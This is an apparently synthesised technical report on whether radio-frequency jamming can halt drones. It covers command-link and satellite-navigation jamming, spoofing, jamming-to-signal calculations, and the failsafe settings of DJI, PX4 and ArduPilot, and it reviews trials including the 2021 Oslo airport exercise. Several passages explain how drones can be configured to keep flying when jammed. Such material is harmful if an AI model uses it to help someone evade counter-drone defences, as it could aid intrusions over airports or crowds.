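# Whether radio-frequency jamming can halt drones with onboard autonomy

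## How drones are controlled and navigated, and how jamming works

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with nobody on board. Most small drones have four electric rotors and a pilot on the ground who steers them by radio. Larger ones often have wings and follow a route loaded before take-off. Radio-frequency jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver can no longer recover the intended signal. Police forces, airport operators and armies use it against drones, and Mobility Engineering's *What is Drone Jamming and How Can it Be Countered?* (2024) counted it among the most common battlefield tactics in Ukraine.

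Jamming disrupts a drone's radio receivers but leaves its motors, battery and onboard software working. It can stop a drone only if the drone needs the lost signal to continue or is programmed to land or turn back without it. Many newer drones have enough sensors and computing power to do without radio for part or all of a flight. Whether jamming can still halt them depends on which radio signals each one uses and how.

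### Orders, position and balance

To fly anywhere useful, a drone needs orders, some knowledge of where it is, and balance.

A piloted drone receives steering commands over the command link, a radio connection that usually also carries video and status data back to the pilot. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), this link typically operates at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, in or near the household Wi-Fi bands, though some drones use mobile-phone networks to fly beyond the pilot's sight. A jammer has to cover whichever band is in use. A Hubsan model, one of the consumer drones used in the field tests in *Jamming and Spoofing Techniques for Drone Neutralization* (Zidane, Silva and Tavares, 2024), can switch to a 4G connection when its 2.4 GHz link suffers interference.

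The two directions of the command link end at different receivers. An antenna on the drone receives the pilot's commands, and an antenna beside the pilot receives the video. A jammer close to the drone may therefore block the commands while the video still reaches the pilot. Jamming can also block the video alone. The drone-security survey *SoK* (2019) describes a test in which jamming the video channel left an operator who could not see the aircraft unable to manoeuvre it, although the steering signal was not jammed.

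Drones usually get their position from satellite navigation. A receiver times the signals from GPS, Galileo, GLONASS or BeiDou satellites and computes its position from the delays. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones have no other source of position for following waypoints, staying inside a permitted area or flying home. Some also carry inertial navigation, which tracks position from a known starting point by adding up measured accelerations and rotations. It needs no radio, but its error grows with time.

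A drone can balance without any signal from outside. A four-rotor drone does not naturally stay level. If one rotor pushes slightly harder than the others, the aircraft tips and slides away. Gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning about each axis, and accelerometers measure the forces on it, which the software uses to work out which way is down. The flight controller, a small onboard computer, reads these sensors many times a second and adjusts the rotor speeds to correct any difference between the measured and intended tilt. This control loop has no radio receiver to jam. It runs entirely over wiring inside the airframe, as Sharifi and colleagues describe it, and radio carries only traffic between the drone and the outside world.

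Field tests by Zidane and colleagues support this. They jammed drones from four makers, all weighing about 250 grams or less, at a Portuguese military camp. When the connection was lost, the DJI and Hubsan drones stayed in the state set by the last signal, and the Autel and ZLL drones began to land. Both responses require a working balance loop. A drone that has lost every radio signal remains stable, and what it does next depends on its software, its battery and any obstacles in its path.

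### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Whether a jammer succeeds depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), which is the jammer's power divided by the wanted signal's power, both measured at the receiver.

The formula follows from geometry. A transmitter sends out power P, and its antenna concentrates that power by a factor G, the gain, in the receiver's direction. In open air the energy spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so at distance d the power passing through each square metre is P·G/(4πd²). The drone's antenna picks up some of the jammer's energy and some of the pilot's. If it picks up both equally well, and both travel through clear air at the same frequency, then dividing one by the other cancels everything except power, gain and distance:

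J/S = (Pj·Gj)/(Ps·Gs) × (ds/dj)²

Here Pj and Ps are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the pilot's controller, Gj and Gs are their antenna gains towards the drone, and dj and ds are their distances from the drone.

If a 0.1-watt controller is 2 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from it, with equal antenna gains, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 1,600 times stronger than the controller's. The jammer has 100 times the power, and being four times as close multiplies that by 16, because received power in free space falls with the square of distance. Radio engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. A ratio of 1,600 is about 32 dB.

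A value of 0 dB means the two signals arrive equally strong. At that point the pilot typically loses control, according to Microwave Journal's *Adapting Counter UAV Systems to the Environment*, although the exact threshold depends on how the remote control codes its messages. The jammer in the example has a large margin, but loses some of it if its operator does not know exactly where in the band the link sits. Noise spread over four times the link's bandwidth puts only a quarter of its power into the frequencies the link uses, which reduces the margin by 6 dB, to 26 dB.

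The result of this formula depends heavily on distance, and both distances change as the drone moves. Suppose the drone flies in a straight line from the pilot to the jammer, 2.5 kilometres apart, with the same transmitters. The pilot's signal is stronger only while the drone is more than ten times closer to the pilot than to the jammer, which is true for about the first 230 metres. If the drone instead stays 2 kilometres from the pilot and the jammer is moved back, the two signals are equally strong when the jammer is 20 kilometres from the drone. The jammer is effective at this range because it is much more powerful than the handheld controller. With a controller of 1 watt instead of 0.1, the pilot's signal would be stronger for about the first 600 metres of the flight, and in the second case the signals would be equal with the jammer a little over 6 kilometres from the drone.

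These figures assume clear air. Close to the ground, the wave reflected off the earth partly cancels the direct one, and received power falls with the fourth power of distance. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses this steeper law for ground radios with low antennas. In its example, two radios are 3 kilometres apart, a jammer is 4 kilometres from one of them, and the jamming at that radio is 3 dB stronger than the signal. If the other radio comes within about 2.5 kilometres, its signal becomes stronger than the jamming, an effect known as burn-through. Under the fourth-power law, with equal antenna heights, the drone example above would give 44 dB instead of 32. A drone well above the ground is closer to the clear-air case, but hills, buildings and trees can make either calculation inaccurate.

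A jammer's advertised range is therefore unreliable, because the actual range depends on the pilot's distance from the drone and the strength of the pilot's transmitter, and the seller can't know either. Microwave Journal reports that field trials have repeatedly failed to confirm suppliers' claims, and that systems sold with a range of 2 kilometres often performed much like those sold with 15. The article describes a product of the German electronics firm Rohde & Schwarz, so its view of competitors should be treated with some caution, but the physics also gives reason to doubt advertised ranges.

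### Hopping, coding and directional antennas

The drone's designers can change the outcome without adding any power.

Frequency hopping is the most common method of resisting jamming. The controller and the drone switch channels together in a sequence they both know in advance, so a jammer fixed on one channel disrupts only the messages sent on that channel. Zidane and colleagues give 30 to 60 channels as typical for the bands that drones use. A jammer that cannot follow the hops has to cover the whole band. The 2.4 GHz band is about 80 MHz wide, and *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* (Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner, 2025) cites measurements in which the control signal takes up to about 2 MHz on any one hop. Spreading the jammer's power over forty times that bandwidth weakens the jamming on each channel by 16 dB. In the worked example, this reduces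 the jammer's margin at 500 metres from 32 dB to 16 dB, which is still enough to favour the jammer, but the distance at which the two signals are equally strong falls from 20 kilometres to a little over 3.

Sweeping a narrow burst of noise back and forth across the band takes less power than covering all of it. But Dułowicz and colleagues note that the burst may not overlap the signal at any given moment, so a sweeping jammer can fall short against a hopping link. A jammer that identifies the particular remote control and adapts its transmission to it does better. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) reports that Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec compared such a jammer with a sweeping jammer of equal power on two common remote-control systems. Theirs worked at 2.4 times the distance on one system and 5.7 times on the other. Under the squared-distance law, those factors equal about 8 and 15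 dB, so tailoring the jammer to the link can recover much of the effectiveness lost to hopping. However, this design is limited to remote controls that someone has already studied.

With coding, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a long, fast, apparently random string of smaller steps, called chips. The receiver lines up its own copy of the string with the incoming signal, so that the wanted chips add together while noise largely averages out. This lets the receiver recover a message from a signal weaker than the noise around it, and the advantage grows with the number of chips per bit. Other codes add redundant data so that the receiver can rebuild a message that is missing a few pieces. All these methods raise the J/S that a jammer needs, so no single threshold fits all drones.

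The short formula assumes that the drone's antenna receives the jammer and the pilot equally well, but a directional antenna may not. The fuller version in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* includes the receiving antenna's gain towards each transmitter. An antenna that is a hundred times more sensitive in the pilot's direction than in the jammer's would take 20 dB off the ratio. Arrays of several antennas can also steer a blind spot towards the jammer. Sharifi and colleagues consider such arrays too bulky for small drones and regard hopping and coding as the practical defences for them. If the jammer is directly between the drone and its pilot, an ordinary directional antenna does not help, because both signals come from the same direction.

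### Why satellite navigation is easier to drown

A drone's satellite receiver works with far weaker signals than its command link. The official GPS signal specification, *IS GPS 200N*, sets the minimum power received on the ground at −158.5 dBW (−128.5 dBm), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, for the basic civilian signal at 1575.42 MHz. The signal is this weak because it spreads out as it travels some 20,000 kilometres from the satellites.

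A one-watt jammer transmits at 30 dBm. Over a kilometre of clear air, a signal at the GPS frequency loses about 96 dB between simple antennas, so a drone at that distance receives the jamming at about −66 dBm. That is about 62 dB above the GPS signal, or 1.6 million times as strong. In the command-link example, the jamming came from a 10-watt jammer half as far away but was only 1,600 times as strong as the command signal.

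GPS coding offsets part of the jammer's 62 dB lead. The civilian signal sends 1,023,000 chips a second to carry 50 bits of data a second, or 20,460 chips per bit, which gives a gain of about 43 dB. That leaves the jammer 19 dB ahead, a factor of about eighty. This rough estimate assumes that all the jamming falls inside the receiver's band and behaves like noise. It also ignores the antenna, which on most drones points at the sky and receives signals from the ground less well. Correcting for these factors can shift the result by many decibels, but a nearby jammer is still far closer to the drone than a satellite in orbit.

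Losing satellite navigation and losing the command link have different consequences. A pilot who still has video and steering can fly a drone without GPS, with more effort. A drone following a stored route has no pilot to take over, and whether it can continue without GPS depends on what other navigation equipment it carries.

### Jamming and spoofing

*Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides hostile transmissions into suppressive and deceptive ones. Suppressive transmission is jamming proper, which drowns out the signal. The best-known deceptive method is spoofing, which sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so that it computes the wrong position or time. Dułowicz and colleagues use the terms differently and class spoofing of the command link as a form of jamming.

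When a drone's receiver is jammed, it loses its satellite signals, and the flight software can detect the loss and trigger a programmed response. A spoofed receiver appears to work normally but reports a false position. That position may stay fixed while the drone moves, or it may follow a path the spoofer chose. A spoofer can therefore sometimes steer an aircraft, which is impossible with jamming noise alone. Zidane and colleagues found that a moving false position, combined with the no-fly zones stored in consumer drones, was particularly effective at making them land or behave erratically.

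Spoofing is harder than jamming because a false signal must have the right structure, whereas noise only has to be strong enough and in the right band. For command links, Dułowicz and colleagues note that the growing number of makers and protocols hinders any universal method. An attacker can combine the two techniques by drowning out the real satellite signals and then sending false ones while the receiver searches for a replacement. Neither jamming nor spoofing of satellite signals affects a drone that does not use a satellite receiver.

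### Five degrees of dependence on radio

Drones differ widely in how much they depend on outside signals in flight. The table lists them from most to least dependent. A failsafe is a preprogrammed response to a fault such as a lost link. Target lock is software that keeps steering the drone toward an object the pilot has marked. Optical navigation estimates motion or position from camera images, with or without a stored map. A learned controller is a neural network, trained from data or in simulation, that turns sensor readings into flight commands.

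| How the drone flies | Command link during flight | Satellite navigation | What continues when both are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by a pilot | Needed throughout | Helpful for hovering, usually needed for flying home | Balance, and whatever failsafe the maker installed |
| Flying a programmed route | Needed only to change or cancel the plan | Usually needed | The stored route, with a position estimate that gets worse |
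| Finishing on target lock | Needed until the pilot has marked the target | Not needed for the final approach | The approach to the target |
| Navigating by camera | Not needed | Not needed | The whole route, as long as the camera can see |
| Flown by a learned controller | Not needed if every input comes from onboard sensors | Not needed on the same condition | Everything the network was trained to do |

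Published surveys broadly support the view that losing radio links matters less the more autonomous a drone is. *UAV Traffic Management* notes that when an autonomous drone loses its command and video links, the ground station can no longer intervene but the drone continues its mission, while the loss is far more critical for less autonomous aircraft. The same survey calls an outage of more than a few seconds unacceptable for flights beyond the pilot's sight. An outage that an air-traffic manager considers a serious fault may therefore achieve nothing for a defender with a jammer.

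A drone can switch between control methods in a single flight. An attack drone may need its pilot for ten minutes and then fly the last few hundred metres on its own. Jamming that would have stopped it earlier is useless during that final stretch, so when the jamming begins can matter as much as its power.

Learned controllers fit the scale less neatly than the rest because their exposure to jamming depends on where their inputs come from, not on whether a neural network or conventional software computes the rotor commands. A network that reads only a camera and a gyroscope has no radio input to jam, but one that also uses satellite position can be as exposed as any drone on a programmed route. Learned controllers still get their own row because they can take over work that used to require a pilot, such as fast flight through obstacles, and so remove the command link from flights that used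 to need it.

Independence from radio also has a drawback for the owner, who cannot order the drone to stop if it does not receive commands. If the owner keeps a command link for that purpose, a jammer that overwhelms the link also blocks the stop order.

### What counts as a halt, and what counts as an off-switch

Halting a drone means making it land, return, hold its position or fall within a stated time. The time limit matters because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the worked example's 500 metres to the jammer in 25 seconds. A landing routine that starts after 30 seconds is too late to protect anyone standing there.

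Some common effects of jamming fall outside this definition. In tests collected in *SoK*, drones without GPS drifted, became hard to control and could no longer fly home, but drifting is not a halt. Neither is continuing to fly forward because that was the last order received. Losing the radio link is not itself a halt either, though the drone may halt afterwards.

An off-switch lets an authorised person reliably stop a machine, whatever the machine's own program is doing. Jamming doesn't meet that standard even when it brings down a consumer drone, because the drone lands only if its maker programmed it to land when jammed. The same jamming can have no effect on the same airframe running different software. Jamming also isn't restricted to authorised people, since anyone with a transmitter can do it.

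*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) describes a system that jams the control link of a small quadcopter when it crosses a boundary. It reports a disconnection rate of 95% within 50 metres over 20 trials. The transmitter was off in the only trial without a disconnection, so by the paper's account jamming cut the link in all 19 trials where it was used. At the 95% confidence level, 19 successes in 19 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%, which may be tolerable in a countermeasure but is far too high for an off-switch.

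Azeem and colleagues also counted the wrong outcome for this purpose. Their paper lists four trials with the jammer on. It records the drone as on the ground in three of them and in mid-air in the fourth, where it then landed. The paper also presents a smooth deceleration to a complete stop at the boundary, but this took place in simulation. Azeem and colleagues describe the enforcement as independent of the drone's cooperation, yet they had fitted the quadcopter with a GPS unit that radioed its position to their base station. An intruder would not supply its position this way, and its response to the broken link would depend on software that the defender did not write.

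## What ordinary drones do when jammed

When jamming cuts off a drone's signal, the drone runs a failsafe that its maker or owner chose before take-off. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, writes its own flight software. Many smaller makers and hobbyists install the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. All three systems measure how long a signal has been missing and then run the chosen action. Owners can change many of these settings.

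### How an autopilot detects a lost link

The drone's receiver passes each valid message from the pilot to the autopilot, and each message restarts a timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, the autopilot treats the link as lost. Until then, the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, which is why PX4's developers want the limit kept short. With a one-second limit, a drone moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres before the autopilot responds. By default, PX4 then makes the drone hover for a further interval, which gives the pilot time to notice and the link time to recover. After that, the drone lands, returns or does whatever else the owner selected. Owners can lengthen the interval so that brief dropouts don't end long flights, or set it to zero.

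The failsafe timer measures only how long the control signal has been missing, so the drone responds to jamming as it would to any other loss of signal. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lists several causes of such a loss, including a pilot switching off the transmitter, a drone flying out of range and a broken wire between the receiver and autopilot.

To trigger the failsafe, jamming also has to block nearly every message. Suppose a controller sends 50 messages a second, the failsafe starts after one second without a message, and a jammer destroys each message with probability p, independently of the others. The failsafe then starts only after 50 losses in a row, which takes (1/p⁵⁰ − 1)/(1 − p) messages on average. If the jammer destroys 99% of messages, the failsafe starts after 1.3 seconds on average. At 90% it takes about 39 seconds, and at 80% almost two hours. At 80%, the pilot still gets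 ten messages a second through, which may be enough to steer with. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so the true times will differ, but partial jamming can leave a drone flying under poor control without triggering the failsafe.

Whether the autopilot detects a lost signal also depends on the receiver. Most new receivers stop sending pulses to the autopilot when they lose contact, according to ArduPilot, but some cheap ones hold every channel at its last value. To the autopilot, this looks like a pilot holding the sticks still, so no failsafe starts and the drone continues on its last command.

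Many drones also have a second connection, to a ground-station computer that shows telemetry and uploads routes. PX4 has a separate time limit and failsafe action for losing this link. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds without telemetry before the company's aircraft turns back, long enough for an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second to cover 1.2 kilometres. When several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 runs the most severe. If the owner has chosen "return" for a lost remote control and "land" for a lost ground station, the drone flies home when only the remote control link is jammed, but lands when both links are.

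### Command link jammed

A drone that has lost only its command link can still determine its position and usually flies home. DJI's *Control Authority*, a page for developers using an older software kit, gives return and landing as the default. On one older consumer model, the return begins after more than three seconds without the controller's signal if the drone has recorded its home point and its compass works, according to the manual as quoted by the forum administrator DJI Wanda. Another model, according to DJI, flies backwards along its route for 50 metres, climbs to a preset height and then flies straight home, unless the owner has selected landing or hovering in the app.

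| Autopilot | When the link counts as lost | What the owner can choose | Can a stored mission continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | After more than 3 seconds on the older model above | Hover, land or return home | Yes, on models with this option |
| PX4 | After a limit the owner sets | Do nothing, hover, return, land, stop the motors or end the flight | Yes, if the owner exempts missions |
| ArduPilot, multi-rotor version | After a limit the owner sets | Do nothing, return, land, brake, or go to a landing point stored in the mission | Yes, if the owner selects it |

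A return to home may protect a site only briefly. The drone flies away from the jammer and usually towards its pilot, so the jamming-to-signal ratio falls and the link may recover. The pilot of a DJI drone can then cancel the return and try again. ArduPilot keeps the drone in its failsafe mode when contact resumes, but the pilot can take over by moving the flight-mode switch to another position and back. Landing stops the drone for longer, but it comes down wherever it happens to be, which may be on a runway or in a crowd.

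In two of ArduPilot's manual modes, the autopilot normally stops the motors immediately if the throttle is at its minimum when the failsafe starts. This makes sense for a drone waiting on the ground, but as written, the rule would also stop the motors of a drone descending with the throttle closed, causing it to fall.

Jamming the control link may have no effect on a drone flying a stored route. DJI support staff told a developer about a setting that determines whether the drone keeps following its planned route when the controller's signal disappears, or stops the route and starts its lost-signal action. PX4 lets the owner set a drone to ignore the loss in several modes, including stored missions and flights directed by a separate computer. ArduPilot has similar exemptions. DJI's older developer kit even let an aircraft complete a whole mission without a remote controller. These options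 allow a survey drone, for example, to continue its route when a hill blocks the signal.

Owners can misread their own drones' settings too. In DJI's support thread *Drone crashed*, DJI staff told an owner that his drone was set to continue its mission after losing the controller signal and had no instruction to return afterwards, so it would hover until its battery ran out. He had expected it to reach its last waypoint, which was above the home point, or to fly home when its battery was low. A jammer operator therefore has little chance of predicting how a stranger's drone is set.

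A drone's response to jamming also depends on where its mission software runs. Dronelink, a flight-planning app for DJI drones, can fly a mission in two ways. By default, the app sends a stream of steering commands by radio, much as a pilot would. If the connection drops, the drone hovers, returns or lands, depending on its DJI settings, according to Dronelink's *What happens if the drone loses connection?* The other method loads the waypoints onto the aircraft. The first method needs the command link throughout, although both flights look equally automatic to an observer.

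### What two link-jamming trials measured

The same distinction explains a result that seems to contradict the rule that autonomy reduces dependence on radio. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*, Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024) jammed a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized research quadcopter, in what they called autonomous and non-autonomous flight. The drone crashed in the autonomous mode but stayed in the air and held its last command in the non-autonomous mode, where a person was at the controls.

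"Autonomous" here meant that a Python program on a laptop flew the drone through a USB radio. Its commands still crossed the link that the jammer was blocking, so the experiment compared two radio-controlled flights and provides no evidence about a drone that carries its mission onboard. Mekdad and colleagues attribute the crash to the Crazyflie's lack of a safe mode. That may explain why nothing stopped the fall, but the drone also lacked a safe mode under manual control, and it stayed in the air. The difference is more likely due to the kind of command each method sends and how long the drone obeys an old one, though the experiment did not separate these factors.

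The halt under manual control was not dependable either, because a drone holding its last command hovers only if that command was to hover. After breaking the original connection, Mekdad and colleagues also took control of the waiting drone from a second radio, which the link's protocol accepted without authentication. These results come from a single drone, and the researchers do not give the number of flights in their account of the attacks.

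The geofencing experiment by Azeem and colleagues reports a larger sample, with 20 trials, but its 95% disconnection rate is weak evidence of how jammed drones behave in flight. The trials listed at 17, 23 and 35 metres from the transmitter took place on the ground, so they can show that the connection broke but not what the aircraft would have done in the air. For the trial at 23 metres, the paper records only a "partial response", and a note explains that the connection was severed and the wings did not respond. The only listed flight under jamming, at 50 metres, ended in a landing.

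One landing in one flight is very weak evidence, because at the 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true landing rate as low as 5%. Some of the 15 unlisted trials may also have been flights, but readers could not tell from the headline figure how they ended.

Azeem and colleagues conclude from the trial with the transmitter switched off that the system does not jam when it shouldn't. But the trial could not have detected a false alarm, because a transmitter without power cannot jam anything. A useful test would have left the system armed while the drone flew inside its permitted area.

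The system may also respond too slowly. It takes 1,033 milliseconds, almost all of it spent waiting for a GPS unit that updates once a second. Azeem and colleagues compare this delay with a reaction window of 20 seconds, the time a drone at 50 metres per second takes to cross a warning zone one kilometre deep. But their jamming trials reached only 50 metres. At 50 metres per second, a drone covers about 52 metres during the delay, so it could enter the tested range and pass over the transmitter before the jamming began. At 10 metres per second it would cover about 10 metres, but any landing routine would still need time after that.

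### Satellite navigation jammed

If jamming blocks satellite navigation but not the command link, a pilot can usually keep flying. A multi-rotor drone running PX4 in Position mode, which holds it over one spot when the pilot releases the sticks, switches to Altitude mode, which holds only its height. DJI's Matrice 200 series, an older professional line, behaves similarly. DJI says that without satellite or camera positioning, the drone uses only its barometer, which controls height. Wind then carries the drone sideways unless the pilot corrects for it.

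According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, a pilot in a manual mode gets a warning and cannot switch to return-to-home, or to any other mode that needs a position, until the fault clears. Jamming satellite navigation can therefore disable return-to-home even when the pilot's command link works perfectly.

If a drone is in an automatic mode when it is jammed, ArduPilot's response depends on its extended Kalman filter (EKF), which combines all the sensor readings into one estimate of position and motion. The filter predicts the drone's position from its accelerometers and gyroscopes and compares the prediction with each new measurement. If the GPS position jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden movement, the filter's confidence falls. It scores position, velocity and compass separately, from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy). If two of the scores stay above a threshold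 for one second, the drone lands by default.

In a log on ArduPilot's page, accidental interference, probably from a powerful radio tower nearby, made the GPS report wrong positions and velocities. The drone switched to landing soon after both scores passed 0.8. A lower threshold can force a landing during hard manoeuvres, while a higher one lets a drone with a false position fly further before it comes down. Setting the threshold to zero turns the check off.

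ArduPilot still accepts tilt commands during this landing, so a pilot with a working link can steer the drone sideways or switch to a manual mode and fly away. INAV, another open-source autopilot, is stricter when a drone is returning or following waypoints. Its developers assume that the pilot may have no control, according to INAV's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, and the software starts an emergency landing after more than two seconds without a valid position.

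A field trial in Cyprus shows that a drone can lose satellite navigation without stopping. *An Autonomous Drone System with Jamming and Relative Positioning Capabilities* (Souli, Kolios and Ellinas, 2022) describes a pursuer drone built to find an intruder by camera, follow it and jam its GPS. The researchers tested the jammer on a DJI Mavic at heights of 25, 30 and 50 metres and distances of 5 and 10 metres. The Mavic lost GPS in every combination except at a height of 50 metres and a distance of 10 metres. In the example they plotted, the jammed track departed widely from the true one.

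The trial's results are GPS losses, satellite counts and tracks, with no landings or returns. They show that the jammer could make a Mavic lose its GPS position at very short range, but not whether this would protect anything. A drone that strays from its intended track may miss its destination or drift into something else.

The pursuer also jammed its own GPS. It tracked its position by combining measurements of radio and television broadcasts with inertial data, but its single radio could not measure broadcasts and jam at the same time, so it paused the jamming whenever its position error grew too large. This kept its error below 6 metres 90% of the time, whereas its GPS was off by more than 6 metres half of the time. The pauses gave the intruder's receiver chances to recover, but Souli and colleagues found that the number of satellites it received kept falling as the jamming episodes accumulated.

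### Both jammed

When both signals are jammed, the drone loses contact with its pilot and can no longer determine its position, so return-to-home fails. To fly home, the autopilot calculates a distance and direction by subtracting its present coordinates from those it stored at take-off. Under jamming, it still has the stored coordinates but not the present ones. The drone can still use its compass to face north and its barometer to stay at 60 metres, but neither instrument shows whether home is north or south.

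According to DJI's manuals for older models, the Matrice 200 series cannot return home when its GPS signal shows fewer than three bars. A Mavic Pro cannot return when GPS is weak or unavailable, according to DJI's *Return-to-home (rth)*. ArduPilot switches from return to landing in the same situation. PX4 first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a home position. If that fails, it tries a normal landing, which requires only an estimate of the drone's position relative to some nearby starting point. A multi-rotor drone with no position estimate at all simply descends.

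A drone that descends without a position estimate drifts with the wind, because the autopilot can keep it level but cannot detect the drift. Descending from 100 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes about 67 seconds, and in that time a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone more than 300 metres. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so PX4 makes them circle at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the position estimate returns, and then descend. They also drift with the wind while circling.

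Some autopilots delay the descent. A newer ArduPilot function lets a multi-rotor drone coast on inertial data after losing GPS, for a time that the owner sets. *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, from the trade publication DroneXL, cites ArduPilot's documentation for a time of 10 to 30 seconds. At 10 metres per second, that is another 100 to 300 metres of flight.

Jamming satellite navigation as well as the control link can work where jamming the link alone fails. Setting PX4 to ignore link loss during missions does not disable its separate position failsafe. If the position estimate becomes invalid in an autonomous mode, that failsafe works through the same sequence of return, landing and descent. The defender still depends on how the owner has configured the position failsafe.

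### Both jammed, with a downward camera

Many consumer drones have one or more cameras facing the ground. Software measures how quickly the ground's texture moves across the image and uses the drone's height to convert this into speed. This technique, called optical flow, uses no radio.

A camera of this kind can prevent the position failsafe from starting. PX4 considers a multi-rotor drone's position estimate invalid when no sensor has supplied a speed or horizontal position for too long, or when the estimated error grows too large. Optical flow counts as one of these sensors, so while the camera has a good view, losing satellite signals alone need not make the estimate invalid. A drone that would otherwise have descended and drifted may then hold its place, and if its link-loss action is to land, it can land on the spot.

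Flying home is harder than hovering because optical flow measures movement, not coordinates, and its errors add up over distance. A drone that had a good satellite position just before jamming could in principle track its movement from there, but it can return only if its software still accepts the resulting estimate as a valid global position. According to DJI's older manuals, returning home requires a GPS signal, so on those models a camera allows a steady hover but no return.

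The camera makes a jammed drone's behavior more orderly, but the drone may stay in the air longer. Jamming both signals may force a drone without the camera down within a minute or two, while one with the camera can stay over the site until its battery runs low if its owner selected "hover". Hovering meets the definition of a halt because the drone holds its position, but it is still overhead and may still be recording video.

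The effect of jamming also depends on the drone's height and the ground below it. DroneXL advises pilots who lose GPS to descend over ground with good visual texture so that camera positioning can resume, and to avoid Sport mode, which turns off the vision system on some models. A drone that is high up or over featureless ground when jamming begins may be unable to use its camera for positioning, and if the control link is also lost, the pilot cannot bring it lower.

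### Who chooses the response

Default settings tend to favour the defender. DJI's developer kit returns and lands the aircraft unless someone changes the setting. ArduPilot lands a drone flying in an automatic mode when its position estimate becomes unreliable, and its radio failsafe defaults to landing if the owner enters an invalid value. An unmodified drone flown by a careless hobbyist is therefore a fairly good target for jamming.

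Owners can change these defaults. They can disable the radio failsafe in both PX4 and ArduPilot, set ArduPilot's position failsafe to only report the problem, or set a DJI drone to finish its route. These are documented menu options that need no new hardware, and software can change some of them without the pilot noticing. For example, a command in a Dronelink mission plan can change DJI's lost-signal action, and the new setting remains after the owner switches apps or batteries. The same drone may therefore respond differently to the same jamming on a later flight.

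A version of PX4 still in development lets owners of drones with parachutes choose to end the flight in cases where the software would otherwise make the drone descend without a position estimate. Jamming a drone with this setting could bring it down faster than jamming an ordinary one, but only because its owner chose the setting.

PX4 also supports a kill switch on the remote control that stops every motor immediately, but link jamming blocks that command like any other, so the drone can only follow its stored response. Someone else wrote that response, usually for a drone that had flown out of range, and the jammer's operator can only trigger it.

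## Jamming at an airport and an air base: Oslo in 2021 and Kleine-Brogel in 2025

From 28 to 30 September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport, Gardermoen, while airliners took off and landed. Police pilots flew ordinary drones, mostly made by DJI, in a zone about two kilometres square and 120 metres high. The organisers chose models like those that real intruders fly. In a preliminary test that July, detectors had picked up 32 drones making 125 illegal flights inside the airport's no-fly zone.

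### What the Oslo exercise graded

The exercise mostly tested detection. INTERPOL (2022) describes four tests, covering passive sensors (which listen or watch for drones), radars, combinations of sensors, and jammers. Only the first three earned points.

A detection system started each flight with 200 points. It gained 50 for detecting the drone, 50 for placing it within 100 metres of its true position, and smaller amounts for details such as its speed, its model and the pilot's location. It could lose up to 100 points for detecting the drone late and up to another 100 for locating it late, in proportion to how much of the flight had passed. It also lost a few points for each false alarm or lost track. The best possible score was 455. Average scores ranged from 223 for radars to 253 for passive sensors.

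These averages leave out some failures. A system code-named BRAGE averaged 399 in the combined-sensor test, but that average covers only two of its three flights. On the third it never detected the drone and scored zero, and counting that flight would lower its average to 266. An operator who waits for an alert before jamming would not have jammed on that flight.

The organisers gave no points for stopping a drone. They mainly wanted to know whether a system could give managers enough information to close part or all of the airport.

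### How far the jammers reached

In the jamming test, each supplier chose a starting distance and jammed a new DJI Mini 2, a 249-gram consumer drone, for ten seconds. If the pilot still had control, the drone moved 100 metres closer and the supplier tried again. The test ended when the pilot lost control and the drone began its programmed return.

Seven of the nine jammers achieved this. The four handheld ones succeeded at 550 to 800 metres, and three stationary ones at 300, 500 and 1,000 metres. Another stationary jammer never cut the link, and the organisers disqualified the ninth jammer for jamming GPS. Each successful jammer worked only once the drone had come 200 to 1,000 metres closer than the supplier's starting distance, though some suppliers may have started far out on purpose to find the limit.

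These distances do not transfer easily to other sites. The results include the drone's distance from the jammer but not from its pilot, and the jamming-to-signal ratio depends on both. Under the squared-distance law, a jammer that works at 600 metres would work only at 300 metres if the pilot were half as far from the drone. Each jammer was also tested only once, against one light drone model with its factory software.

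INTERPOL's report calls cutting the command link a "cooperative" countermeasure because it relies on the drone to behave as designed. A net is non-cooperative because it works whatever the drone's software does. The report warns that drones do not reliably follow their failsafes, and that drones without a failsafe may crash or fly away.

The report also warns that criminals can easily modify drones to avoid detection and identification, by changing the control frequency, flying a pre-planned route or connecting through a mobile-phone modem. INTERPOL did not jam any drones modified in these ways, so the exercise did not measure how these changes affect jamming. The jammers at Oslo had permission to transmit only around 2.4 and 5.8 GHz. A drone controlled on another frequency or over a mobile network could be outside those bands, and a drone flying a stored route may not need a link at all.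 When explaining their choice of common off-the-shelf drones, the organisers suggested that a skilled attacker would most likely get past any commercial system for detecting or defeating drones.

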